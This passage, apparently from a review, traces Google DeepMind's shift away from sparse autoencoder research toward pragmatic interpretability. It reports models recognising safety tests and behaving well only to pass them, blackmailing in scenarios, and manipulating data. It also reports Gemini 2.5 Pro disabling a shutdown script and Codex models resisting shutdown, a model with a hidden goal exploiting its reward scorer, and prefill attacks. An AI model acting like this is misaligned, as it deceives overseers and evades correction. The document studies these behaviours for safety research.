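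Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from two small Gemma chat models. They tested this with the biology questions of WMDP, a dataset used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons of mass destruction. Intervening on some individual latents about biology could make the model fail a subset of the questions, with minimal side effects on other subjects.

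However, setting the latents to zero was ineffective, so they had to scale the activations to negative values. If a latent fires at strength 2, zeroing it removes 2 units of its direction from the activation vector, whereas multiplying its strength by −10 replaces them with 20 units pointing the other way. The failure of zeroing suggests that the latents did not contain all of the knowledge, since zeroing them would otherwise have removed it.

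To cover several topics, Farrell and colleagues had to intervene on several latents at once. This caused side effects similar to or larger than those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing technique that fine-tunes the model. The group concluded that either SAEs or the methods of intervening would have to improve before SAE-based unlearning could compete. Better methods may have been possible, as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports success with an intervention that takes effect only under a certain condition. SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for SAEs, later adopted Farrell and colleagues' set-up as one of its tests.

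The evidence on steering was mixed. In the April 2024 update, a single "anger" latent steered GPT-2 XL better than the existing vector. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy later found that SAEs could help construct better steering vectors. But in *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that even simple baselines steered better than SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that SAEs are not competitive for steering.

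A simple way to compute a steering vector is to take the average activation on examples with a concept and subtract the average on examples without it. A commenter on the March 2025 post recalled tests from 2023, which did not include SAEs, in which this method worked really well for both steering and classification. In the commenter's recollection, directions learned by linear probes worked well for classification but not for steering. A good baseline for detecting a concept may therefore be a poor one for controlling it, so researchers have to choose baselines separately for each task.

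Detecting deception is closer to the uses the DeepMind team had hoped for. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, tried SAE probes for this and found that linear probes did better. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) made a simpler comparison, testing how well SAE latents and the model's own neurons separate different geographic facts in GPT-2 small. The latents did worse than the neurons, which SAEs were supposed to improve on.

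### Tasks on which SAEs did well

The clearest improvement over baselines came from *Sieve* (2024), by Karvonen, Pai and colleagues at Tilde Research. They wanted to stop a model from writing code that used regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text). With few labelled examples, turning off the relevant SAE latents prevented this better than the baselines did.

Smith and colleagues accepted the comparison but thought the setting somewhat niche. "Is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily, unlike harmful intent or deception. The shortage of labels may also have helped the SAE, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that scarce data alone gave SAE probes no average advantage in classification. Smith and colleagues regarded *Sieve* as one of two applications where SAEs seemed to be the best available method. In the other, Smith and Brinkmann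 (2024) used SAEs to find undesirable features in a preference model, which scores a chatbot's replies by how much people are expected to like them. Each study examined one example in detail, so the two are weak evidence of how often SAEs would be the best method elsewhere.

Auditing is a different kind of task because the auditor does not know what to look for. Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden goal and asked teams to discover it. SAE-based techniques at first seemed to be the best tools for this, but semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, turned out to be a good baseline. Marks took this mainly as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he and his colleagues had realised. The baseline works only when the auditor has the training data.

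Marks and colleagues used a method called SHIFT to remove gender-related latents from a profession classifier, using the Bias in Bios dataset. SHIFT is meant for cases where the researcher already knows that the classifier may rely on gender but has no labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Without such examples, an ordinary probe has no basis for learning one rather than the other, but a person can read the latents and identify which ones relate to gender.

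Marks was more impressed by this than by the discovery that the classifier used gender. The only other technique he knew of that works under these conditions is a concept bottleneck network, which has to make its predictions through human-readable concepts. He was less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems because deleting gendered words had worked, but he thought the argument for SHIFT still held.

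His example of a harder problem was a model that might be telling people either what it believes is correct or what *they* believe is correct. If people write the labels, the two kinds of answer can be the same on every labelled example, and there is no list of words to delete that would separate them. Someone replied that researchers could probably tell the two apart if they put as much work into creating data as they put into interpretability. Results on Bias in Bios can't settle that disagreement, because deleting words is enough to solve the Bias in Bios task.

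### Results by task

| Task | SAE result | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 classification tasks, ample data | Slight average loss when added to the toolkit | Usually logistic regression | Baseline |
| The same tasks with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data | No average gain | Usually logistic regression | Baseline |
| Eight tasks with unfamiliar data | Worse overall, with a clear failure on translation | Logistic regression | Baseline |
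| Classification using the whole prompt | Won on 8.7% of datasets | Attention-style probe | Baseline |
| Finding faults in datasets | Found bad labels and a spurious pattern | Logistic regression, with inspection of what it responds to | Draw, with SAEs easier to use |
| Detecting biology misuse | Slightly better | Probe on max-pooled activations | SAE, against a weak baseline |
| Detecting deception | Worse | Linear probe | Baseline |
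| Unlearning dangerous biology | Worked on some questions; similar or larger side effects over several topics | Representation Misdirection for Unlearning | Baseline |
| Steering in *AxBench* | Worse | Simple steering methods | Baseline |
| Preventing regular expressions in code | Better with few labels | The other methods in *Sieve* | SAE |
| Finding a model's hidden goal | Seemed the best method at first | Semantic search | Unclear |
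| Removing gender bias from a profession classifier | Reduced the bias without labels that separate gender from profession | Deleting gendered words | Unclear |

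## The March 2025 decision and the dispute over what the evidence supports

In the March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues said they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research to understand and improve SAEs themselves. Less than a year earlier, Google DeepMind had named this research as one of the team's two main goals.

The team kept SAEs as a tool and did not think everyone else should stop working on them. It expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations, especially for exploring failures that nobody can yet explain.

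The team was more pessimistic about SAEs transforming the field. It was also pessimistic about related methods such as transcoders, which imitate a component of the model instead of reconstructing its activations, and crosscoders, which can read several layers at once. It thought that none of these was likely to be a game-changer soon, and that plausibly none ever would be. It therefore speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. The large investment had made most sense if SAEs could transform everything else researchers wanted to do with interpretability, though SAEs could still be worth keeping if they helped only occasionally.

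Smith and colleagues said they could imagine returning to SAE research if they found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems. They did not say how much progress would be enough.

### The SAE research they still encouraged

Smith and colleagues wanted researchers to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which had been the purpose of the team's own Gated and JumpReLU designs. They suggested other projects instead:

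- Find out what limits SAEs, especially on downstream tasks, and develop ways to measure those limits.
- Take a known defect, work out its cause, change the SAE to fix it, and check that the defect has shrunk. Their example of recent progress was Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange latents in nested groups. This fairly small change to the loss seemed to have substantially reduced feature absorption.
- Train SAEs of acceptable quality much more cheaply, or get similar results from other ways of grouping features.

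The last suggestion accepts lower quality to save resources, which makes sense for a researcher who wants a useful tool but not for one who wants a complete and correct list of the model's true concepts. Smith and colleagues thought that current SAEs were clearly far from producing such a list, and they were unsure whether "true concepts" exist at all.

The team continued to do interpretability research. It chose to work on model diffing (comparing how two models differ internally), models that researchers deliberately train to be deceptive, and "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

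### Why many weak results might add up

Smith and colleagues found the harmful-intent result disheartening but said it would not have changed their direction on its own. Nobody knows which tasks suit SAEs best, so any single failure might come from a poor choice of task. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise said their study could not rule out SAEs being useful for other tasks.

Smith and colleagues based their case for changing direction on the overall record. They reasoned that if current SAEs were a large advance, it should not be so hard to find compelling cases where they beat the baselines. The team knew of negative results in probing, unlearning and steering, and most of the positive results came from niche settings. It did see some "signs of life" in auditing, in generating hypotheses about labelled texts, and in unlearning for diffusion models, which generate images. In *Takeaways From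 Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels similarly concluded that SAEs were exciting but that there was not yet much evidence that they were useful in their current form.

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers helps to test this argument. Suppose someone starts with even odds that current SAEs are a large practical advance. Suppose also that SAEs would lose to the baseline on 56% of tasks if they were such an advance, and on 80% if they were not. Each loss then multiplies the odds by 0.56/0.80 = 0.7, which is called the likelihood ratio. After n independent losses, the probability that SAEs are a large advance is

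$$P = \frac{0.7^{\,n}}{1 + 0.7^{\,n}}$$

One loss lowers the probability from 50% to 41%, which is too small a change to justify reorganising a research team, but five lower it to about 14%. The team is therefore right that weak results can add up to a strong case, if the results are independent.

If the five losses are related closely enough to count as only two, the probability is about 33%. There are reasons to expect some overlap. DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment shares authors with the largest probing study and the unlearning study, and the two probing experiments used the same layer and the same family of SAEs. A flaw in those SAEs, or in the researchers' shared methods, could have caused several of the failures. But Kantamneni and colleagues also found no gain on a Llama model with another group's SAEs, and Apollo Research's result on deception came from outside the team.

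The few successes matter at least as much as the overlap. With the same invented numbers, each win multiplies the odds by 0.44/0.20 = 2.2, so two wins after five independent losses bring the probability back to 45%. The team's conclusion therefore depends on giving the wins less weight. It had a reason to do so, since an SAE can easily capture a concept like "is a regular expression" and might win on such a task even if SAEs were not a large advance. If each win multiplies the odds by only 1.2, the probability is 19%.

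Smith and colleagues admitted that it was unexpectedly hard to judge how much to conclude from results like these. They compared themselves to people with a hammer looking for a nail. A success on one well-chosen task might not carry over to others, and even several successes might not justify the effort of developing and training SAEs.

### Against SAEs, or against interpretability?

In his exchange with Nanda on X, Marks called many of these sources of evidence reasonable. But he thought that some of them should lower people's estimate of interpretability as a whole, and not only of SAEs. He distinguished several cases:

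| Evidence | What Marks thought it counted against |
|---|---|
| SAEs reconstruct activations poorly or have unclear latents | SAEs, for anyone who had not expected these flaws |
| Inspecting what a linear probe responds to also exposes spurious correlations | Mostly SAEs, because the credit moves to another interpretability method |
| Semantic search of the training data helps to find a model's hidden goal | Almost entirely interpretability as a whole |
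| An obvious method from outside interpretability beats SAEs at a task | Almost always interpretability as a whole |

Marks put most uses of linear probes in the last row. He did not consider it interpretability to use a probe only as a classifier, because doing so teaches the user nothing about how the model works.

If he is right, the linear probe's success at detecting harmful requests gives no reason to move from SAEs to another kind of interpretability. Only the defects of SAEs themselves, or better prospects for the new directions, could justify that move.

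Marks also thought that researchers had shown bad judgement in choosing applications, which somewhat weakens his first point. If there was never much reason to expect interpretability to help with a task, failing at it is weak evidence against both interpretability and SAEs. The likelihood ratio for that failure in the calculation above would be close to 1.

Neel Nanda replied that the probing experiment was only one reason for such a drastic change. He said his view had changed because several downstream tests had failed, SAEs had proved to have many defects, and their successes were either niche or limited to discovery. The defects he listed included missing features and low sensitivity, meaning that a latent often fails to fire on text that fits its description. He found it awkward to present this overall judgement alongside the probing experiment, which was a more emotionally salient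 part of it. He agreed that the choice of tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions. Marks's own experiment with a hidden goal had partly inspired Nanda's interest in tasks that involve debugging or understanding a model.

Nanda's colleagues drew different conclusions. Arthur Conmy had lowered his expectations of interpretability more broadly and, since the early experiments, had mostly worked on model internals and evaluations instead of mechanistic interpretability. He thought SAEs were still underperforming relative to the field's investment, even after that day's progress with cross-layer transcoders, which researchers use to trace a computation through a model's layers. In his view, a lot still had to go right before SAEs would directly improve safety in ways that other methods could not.

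Senthooran Rajamanoharan largely accepted Marks's reasoning about strong baselines, including the part that counts against interpretability in general, but he still thought the field worthwhile. Researchers can now answer many questions about why a model did something by looking only at its inputs and outputs, and he thought this might stop working in future.

### What a well-chosen task would look like

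Marks had promised to explain which tasks he would choose. He first argued, in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, that practical tests are valuable because a convincing explanation can be an illusion. His favourite example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its classification. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that the maps looked just as convincing for a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

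He asked for a "fair fight", in which interpretability has to beat the best alternative under the same conditions. For example, a technique that uses some example data to make a model more honest should be compared with telling the model to be honest and with training it on that data. He did not require interpretability to beat alternatives that could also use newly collected data. He expected SHIFT, his own method for removing gender-related latents from a classifier, to lose to such alternatives. He would also worry that SHIFT might be just "fancy token deletion" until someone found a task where it worked and deleting words did not.

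In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks offered a rule for choosing tasks. He argued that ordinary machine learning will probably beat interpretability when a problem is easy to produce and detect in a model's behaviour. His examples were accurate classifiers, steering from demonstrations and resistance to jailbreaks. The rule would have predicted many of the failures that the DeepMind team cited, but Marks published it after those failures, so they don't test it independently.

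The harmful-intent task does not fit the rule neatly. The team had plenty of labelled prompts, but a real monitor would still be short of data because nobody can collect examples of jailbreaks that do not exist yet. The team therefore had some reason to hope that SAEs would help. However, the linear probe was nearly perfect on jailbreaks that were not in its training data, which left almost nothing for interpretability to improve.

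### Discovery and oversight

Tom McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, wrote that the decision confused him a little. He suggested that he and the team might disagree about what counts as "fundamental SAE research" and what interpretability is for. He preferred to talk about "interpreter models", a wider class that includes SAEs. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* described SAEs as the most successful of these models so far. He was excited that interpreter models learn without labels, which he called the only way to learn something new.

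Nanda agreed that finding "unknown unknowns" remained promising, but said this was a weaker claim than the original hopes for SAEs. Most of the good applications he knew of involved discovery or generating hypotheses. He leaned towards making this the field's central focus, though he saw good arguments on both sides.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) made a similar argument a few months later. It argues that the negative results come from tasks that act on concepts the researcher already knows, whereas the recent positive results come from discovering unknown ones. If so, most of the failures the DeepMind team cited provide little evidence about the use McGrath cared about.

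Rajamanoharan expected less from SAEs as tools for discovery. He saw them as one unsupervised method among others, like clustering algorithms, and did not expect them to find the "true representational directions" in a model. In his view, such methods can give a quick first impression, but they often leave things out or divide the data in unhelpful ways. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, he thought, a method that uses labels will probably work better. He was also unsure whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs and require no large training run.

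Existing results support that doubt. Semantic search did well at uncovering a hidden goal, and a linear probe revealed that a dataset's labels depended on punctuation, although the researchers had first noticed the problem through an SAE latent. Learning without labels is therefore not the only way to discover something unexpected. But few studies have compared how quickly or reliably people make such discoveries with and without SAEs.

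The two sides also disagreed about whether an early lack of usefulness is a bad sign. Smith and colleagues had assumed that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. Marks similarly believed that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version of it should be useful now. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, took the opposite view in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with him and McGrath. He said that unsupervised learning "often looks worse until suddenly it looks better", and recalled that language models pre-trained on large collections of text once did worse than models built for a single purpose.

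That precedent shows that giving up early can be a mistake, but it does not help anyone decide when to stop, because a method that will never work also looks worse at first. In the same interview, McGrath said his company could not yet productively spend a million dollars on training one interpreter model, because it needed better algorithms first. His position was closer to the DeepMind team's than it appears from the exchange on X, because both wanted new ideas more than larger versions of the existing SAEs.

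McGrath gave an example of a problem that a larger SAE cannot solve. If a model represents something as a position on a circle, the angle alone describes it completely, but an SAE can keep adding latents for different points on the circle without ever representing the angle. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (March 2026), he and Balsam explained Goodfire's own shift from SAEs towards geometric structure of this kind.

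Marks estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value came from discovering unanticipated problems, and suspected that Nanda and Rajamanoharan would put the figure close to 100%. He thought most of the value lay in overseeing how a model reaches its answers when no available data separates good reasoning from bad. This would not require SAEs to provide a complete list of concepts. Marks said he had always treated them as a tool for "fancy clustering", and he accepted that people who had hoped for such a list had more reason to be disappointed.

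Better data can be hard to get. In an example Marks later gave, every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy X-ray from another. A classifier trained on them may learn to recognise the hospital. Collecting better data could mean moving sick patients between hospitals. Someone who could identify the classifier's hospital-related features could remove those features instead. Marks still advised people with a real problem to try harder to get better data before turning to interpretability.

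In a more extreme case, a model behaves well only because it is waiting for a chance to do serious harm. By assumption, it passes every behavioural test researchers can devise, so more such tests cannot distinguish it from a trustworthy model, but examining its internal reasoning might. Marks's hidden-goal experiment offers limited support for this hope. The model had odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and interpretability methods could reveal that it was thinking about flaws in the system that scored its answers. But some methods that looked only at behaviour also worked well.

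## The December 2025 post and the team's work since

A milder version of this problem appeared in a commercial model in 2025, and the DeepMind team made it the lead example of its next major forum report, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Neel Nanda wrote the post with seven colleagues, including Joshua Engels, who had co-led the study of 113 classification tasks. They announced that the team, which had lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders in March 2025, had now also given up the goal those tools had served, completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead use its skills wherever they could help make artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) go well.

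### The model that recognised its tests

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ran its existing alignment tests, which put a model in invented situations and record whether it misbehaves, for example by blackmailing someone. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. The 0% was therefore poor evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

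Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by making a steering vector for the model's recognition of tests and subtracting it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, much like the "anger" vector that Turner and colleagues built for GPT-2 XL in 2023.

SAEs did not beat this vector, although in 2024 the DeepMind team would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this one. The team was struck that it could not think of any other method it expected to do better than the simple vector.

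Both percentages come from DeepMind's summary of another company's work. OpenAI also lists Sonnet 4.5 among the models whose awareness of being tested has affected alignment results, which supports the direction of the change but not its size. The 8% figure is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use, because the tests are contrived and the steering only partly solved the problem.

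The vector might also have changed something besides the model's recognition of tests. Suppose the prompt about a test also activates concepts related to ethics, and the vector is one part "this is a test" and 0.3 parts "be careful to behave well". Subtracting twice the vector removes two parts of the first and 0.6 parts of the second, and either change could produce blackmail. With only one pair of prompts, the unwanted part can't be averaged out. The DeepMind team did not believe this had happened with Sonnet 4.5, but called it an important possibility to check.

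Lindsey's team found several other vectors that completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail. The model may still have recognised the tests without mentioning them, or the vector that did lead to blackmail may have had a side effect. Counting how often a model mentions tests cannot distinguish these explanations.

### North Stars and proxy tasks

The DeepMind team used the same case to explain how it now chooses projects. It starts with a reason the work could matter, here that people need to know how well aligned future models are. From this it derives a *North Star*, a more manageable goal that would be a real step forward. In this case, the goal is to stop models from acting differently when they are being tested. Nobody can test this on models that do not exist yet, so the team needs a *proxy task*, which gives measurable feedback on today's models.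 The proxy task here is to suppress, in a current model, a behaviour that depends on recognising a test.

A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researcher of progress towards the North Star. It also matters which number the researcher tries to improve. When steering Sonnet 4.5, the researcher has to aim to suppress its recognition of tests and only observe how often it misbehaves. A researcher who adjusted the steering until the model misbehaved more often would learn nothing from the higher rate.

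*Method minimalism* means trying the simplest methods first and building something new only if they fail. The team illustrates this with an experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's large model at the time. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and was told that if it asked for the next problem, it would be shut down before finishing them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

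The team read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt gave shutdown priority over the maths, the model always complied. The team did not need access to the model's activations, and ended the investigation there because the simple method had worked. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clarified instructions, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

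*Time-boxing* is for researchers who want to explore before they have a proxy task. They set a time limit in advance, which the team thinks should ideally be two weeks, and then look for a task that their findings help with. If they can't find one, they drop the project or extend the limit once.

Lindsey's team started its work on Sonnet 4.5 with a question rather than a task. It wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment, and found that the model blackmailed people more. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. The DeepMind team thought his group could explore freely because it had excellent judgement and was among the first to study the internals of new models, where there was still plenty to find. The lead example is therefore better evidence for checking discoveries against a task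 than for starting with one.

These ideas also led the team to widen its scope. It had previously focused on research that both used a model's internals and aimed to explain the model, but it now accepts work that does either. Examples include steering Sonnet 4.5, which used internals without explaining much, and reading Gemini's chain of thought, which explained its behaviour without using internals.

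### What reconstruction error could not tell the team

The team thought it had made "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 SAE work. It had judged its progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but now believed it would have learned much faster from proxy tasks.

The team had originally wanted to know whether SAEs could turn any activation into something a person can interpret. In the six months after Bricken and colleagues published their SAE results, the team felt that it learned little about this either way. SAEs still worked when researchers scaled them up to frontier models, and new designs lowered the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low the error had to be. An error of zero would have been a clear success but seemed unrealistic, and the team could not tell from a smaller, nonzero error what it could do with an SAE.

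In the harmful-intent experiment, for example, the information an SAE discarded mattered far more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones, and reconstruction error alone would not have shown the difference.

The missing information may include concepts that researchers want. Google DeepMind points out that larger SAEs have new latents for concepts that were previously part of the reconstruction error, so the error is not just interference between overlapping directions. The team saw no sign of the error going away. The team thought that even ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged by what it makes possible on real tasks.

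The post describes SAEs as "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but the team thinks researchers who already know what they want to study will do better by building a dataset for it. The team concluded that SAEs did not justify the field's level of investment, though not that they were useless. As a partial exception, the post mentions that Nguyen and colleagues found SAEs seemed better for building classifiers of personal information, though the SAE did worse when the data was only in English.

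The team remained interested in SAE research with a main goal other than lower reconstruction error. For instance, researchers might look for evidence that a model is secretly working against its users, and test their methods on models deliberately given hidden goals.

### Latents for familiar names

The team's main example of discovery came from Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whom it supervised through MATS, a research mentoring programme. They were using SAEs to study hallucinations, false statements that models output as fact. They came across latents that seemed to activate on the name of a person or thing only if the model had learned facts about it, and others that seemed to activate only if it had not.

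This suggested that a model represents whether it recognises a name. Obeso and Ferrando tested this by steering the model with the latents. Depending on the direction, the model made up answers when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or said "I don't know" to simple questions. This gave them, after the fact, the proxy task of finding an intervention that changes whether the model answers.

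There are many ways to make a model say "I don't know" more or less often, so success at that task would not be impressive by itself. The result is more convincing because the search that found the latents did not involve refusals. If the latents had merely been correlated with famous names, there would have been little reason to expect them to control refusals.

Google DeepMind valued this work more as evidence that SAEs are useful for exploration than for what it revealed about hallucinations. But the work did not compare SAEs with other methods, so it does not show how long the same discovery would have taken without an SAE. Rajamanoharan had raised that question about other methods of generating hypotheses. Once Obeso and Ferrando had the hypothesis, a researcher could have collected known and unknown names and trained a probe on them, as the team recommends.

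### Curiosity and fundamental science

In a reply to the post, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that asking how a project will have an impact steers people away from important science. He said Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, let alone limited themselves to plans that would pay off within ten years. He thought much of AI safety had given up on fundamental understanding, and that pragmatic interpretability was another step away from it, though more principled than most.

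The team had already partly conceded this point in the post. It accepted that undirected curiosity might produce the most important breakthroughs and that some of the field should work this way, though its members disagreed about how much of the field. But it thought researchers' enjoyment of this work led them to do more of it than its value justified, so an additional researcher would probably do more good with a pragmatic approach. Leo Gao, who had trained SAEs on GPT-4, published a case for ambitious interpretability a few days later.

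Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the March 2025 post, objected to Ngo's suggestion that people doing incremental work had given up. He said many of them believe such work can greatly reduce the risk from AI, and that most progress in the world is incremental. His examples included AI control, which is meant to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned, and monitoring a model's chain of thought.

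Ngo then clarified his view by distinguishing three kinds of work: persuasion meant to influence politicians and company leaders, engineering that makes models safer, and science that seeks fundamental understanding. He thought that ambitious interpretability had aimed at science, and that pragmatic interpretability aimed at engineering but might mostly produce persuasive evidence. Research on stopping models from acting differently in tests could be either engineering or persuasion, because it might improve models or merely provide better evidence of danger.

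Shah also argued for incremental work on the grounds that small improvements help much more when the outcome is uncertain than when disaster is nearly inevitable. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s measures how well prepared people are. Increasing s by 0.2 raises the chance from 50% to 55% if s starts at 0, but only from 0.7% to 0.8% if s starts at −5. Ngo put the chance of disaster below 50%, so Shah found it odd that Ngo expected so little from engineering.

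Their main disagreement, though, was whether such work increases s at all, and neither offered evidence that would settle it. Ngo was unsure whether most engineering and policy work was good, bad or neutral overall, and considered mechanistic interpretability one of only two areas that seemed robustly good. Shah agreed that any kind of work could backfire but expected engineering as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

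The SAE work of 2024 does not settle the question either. The team had an ambitious goal, but it also spent months reducing reconstruction error. The work is therefore much stronger evidence against relying on that metric than against curiosity-driven research.

### Drifting tasks and Google's interests

Like reconstruction error, a proxy task can fail to track the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives people strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for differences between the task and the North Star, and to change the task when it stops tracking that goal.

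A commenter argued that tasks on ordinary current models are especially likely to mislead. In a prefill attack, researchers write the beginning of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. This works well now, but a more capable model might notice the attack. The commenter suggested making an artificial test model that knows about prefill attacks. The team accepted artificial models for testing a specific prediction, but doubted that exploring them freely would lead to discoveries that hold for real ones. It preferred to use a natural case, such as Sonnet 4.5, where one exists.

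In the post, the team also denied that it had changed direction to prove itself useful to Google, saying it had a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact. It added that people outside the AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for broadly the same approach. The denial alone is weak evidence, but the outside support shows that people without Google's incentives could reach the same conclusion.

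### Gemma Scope 2

Three weeks after explaining why it had lowered the priority of SAE research, the team released a larger set of SAEs, which it announced on the forum on 22 December 2025 in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The new release has SAEs for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, up to the 27-billion-parameter one, whereas the original covered only selected layers of the largest Gemma 2 model. The new release also includes transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders.

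Google's *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT* offers SAEs for the 4-billion-parameter chat model. They have about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 or a million latents and a target L0 of 10–20, 30–60 or 60–150. Google generally recommends one of the two middle sizes and the middle L0 range. Gemma Scope 2, the new version of the project that Lieberum and colleagues started in 2024, also uses Matryoshka training, which the team had singled out as progress in its March 2025 post.

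The release is consistent with the team's decision to keep SAEs as a tool, and the forum announcement mentions that fundamental research on them is a lower priority. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the release was meant to help people outside the company study Gemma 3. But a ready-made collection makes SAEs easier to use than alternatives nobody has prepared, so it may keep outside researchers working on a method the team considers overfunded.

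### The posts of June 2026

The Google DeepMind team's next forum reports were about other subjects. The team's collection of its posts, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, lists five from June 2026. By then the team called itself the Language Model Interpretability team, without the word "mechanistic". The experiments in the first four posts do not use SAEs, and the fifth post is about training a model on invented documents.

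Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* complicates the lesson of Sonnet 4.5. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Gemini through three sets of invented situations and had another language model read its reasoning for clear signs that it thought the situation was not real. They then compared Gemini's behaviour according to what it thought was going on:

| What Gemini thought it was facing | Unethical actions, compared with Gemini's overall rate |
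|---|---|
| A trap or an attempt to make it break its rules | Fewer |
| A test of its ethics or safety | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of its abilities | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

In one case, Gemini recognised "a classic AI ethics test", then manipulated data anyway while calling the puzzle clever. A model that recognises a test may therefore look worse, as well as better, than it would in ordinary use. The comparison does not prove that Gemini's beliefs caused its actions, and the reasons the model gives may not have affected its choice.

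This also limits what steering can show. If a model behaves perfectly in a test but misbehaves once researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, that is worth investigating. Steering might also improve the behavior of a model that misbehaves because it thinks it is solving a puzzle, but the team would regard that as only weak evidence that the model is safe.

The next post returned to model diffing, one of the directions the team had chosen in March 2025. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a language model that prompts two other models and looks for consistent differences in their answers. It can send several prompts at a time for up to ten turns, and it starts by assuming the two models are identical. It has access only to their answers, not their activations or reasoning.

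In 50 runs on each pair of models, the agent found differences between them, and those the team checked held up. For example, Gemini 3 Flash named many of its fictional heroes "Elias Thorne", unlike its predecessor. The team also tested the agent on models with hidden rules, such as avoiding the letter "e" when a prompt contained quotation marks. The agent was better at identifying what had changed than when the change applied. On the subtle changes chosen for the comparison, it almost always did better than a similar agent that could question only one model.

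The agent failed on a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. It reported shorter answers and less formatting, and the differences the team checked seemed real, but it never found the intended one. The team blamed the failure on the training's many side effects. This explanation is plausible, but an auditor using the agent to look for a secret would still have missed it.

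These agents compete with SAEs at discovery, the use for which the December 2025 post still recommended SAEs. Four months before the agents appeared, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Nanda and Conmy, tested SAE-based methods against asking a language model to describe the differences between models. The SAE-based methods compare models through the latents that their text or activations produce. The simpler approach was competitive, which narrows the set of discoveries for which an SAE has a clear advantage. The study concerned differences in behaviour, however, so it does not show that SAEs are useless for discovering what happens inside a model.

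### Where Gemini's habits come from

The remaining June posts are about how training shapes a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* looks at supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had so far been trained only on general text, and fine-tuned them on Gemini's example replies. On a range of safety tests, these models scored very similarly to the finished models, which had also had reinforcement learning (training by reward). The team had not expected this, and warned that it might not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

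Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* reports that deleting bad example replies from training data is often surprisingly ineffective at preventing bad habits. Engels and Nanda trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, a fully open model, and varied only the replies. With replies written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often refused to accept that the year was 2026, and it blackmailed people in an artificial scenario. These habits largely disappeared with the replies in Olmo's training data, which came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

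They then looked for the examples responsible and found 734 prompts whose replies contained dates. Replacing Gemini's replies to those prompts with the ones from Olmo's training data removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They got the same result for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. The model apparently learned each habit from the remaining Gemini replies unless it also saw examples of better behavior. Engels and Nanda did not know whether it was picking up milder versions of the habit from those replies or inferring a whole personality from them.

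McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, tried to give Gemini 3 Flash good traits instead. They trained it on invented documents about the traits and the reasons for them, then fine-tuned it on chats. They found that the chat training instilled the traits robustly, including in unfamiliar situations.

### Probes in production

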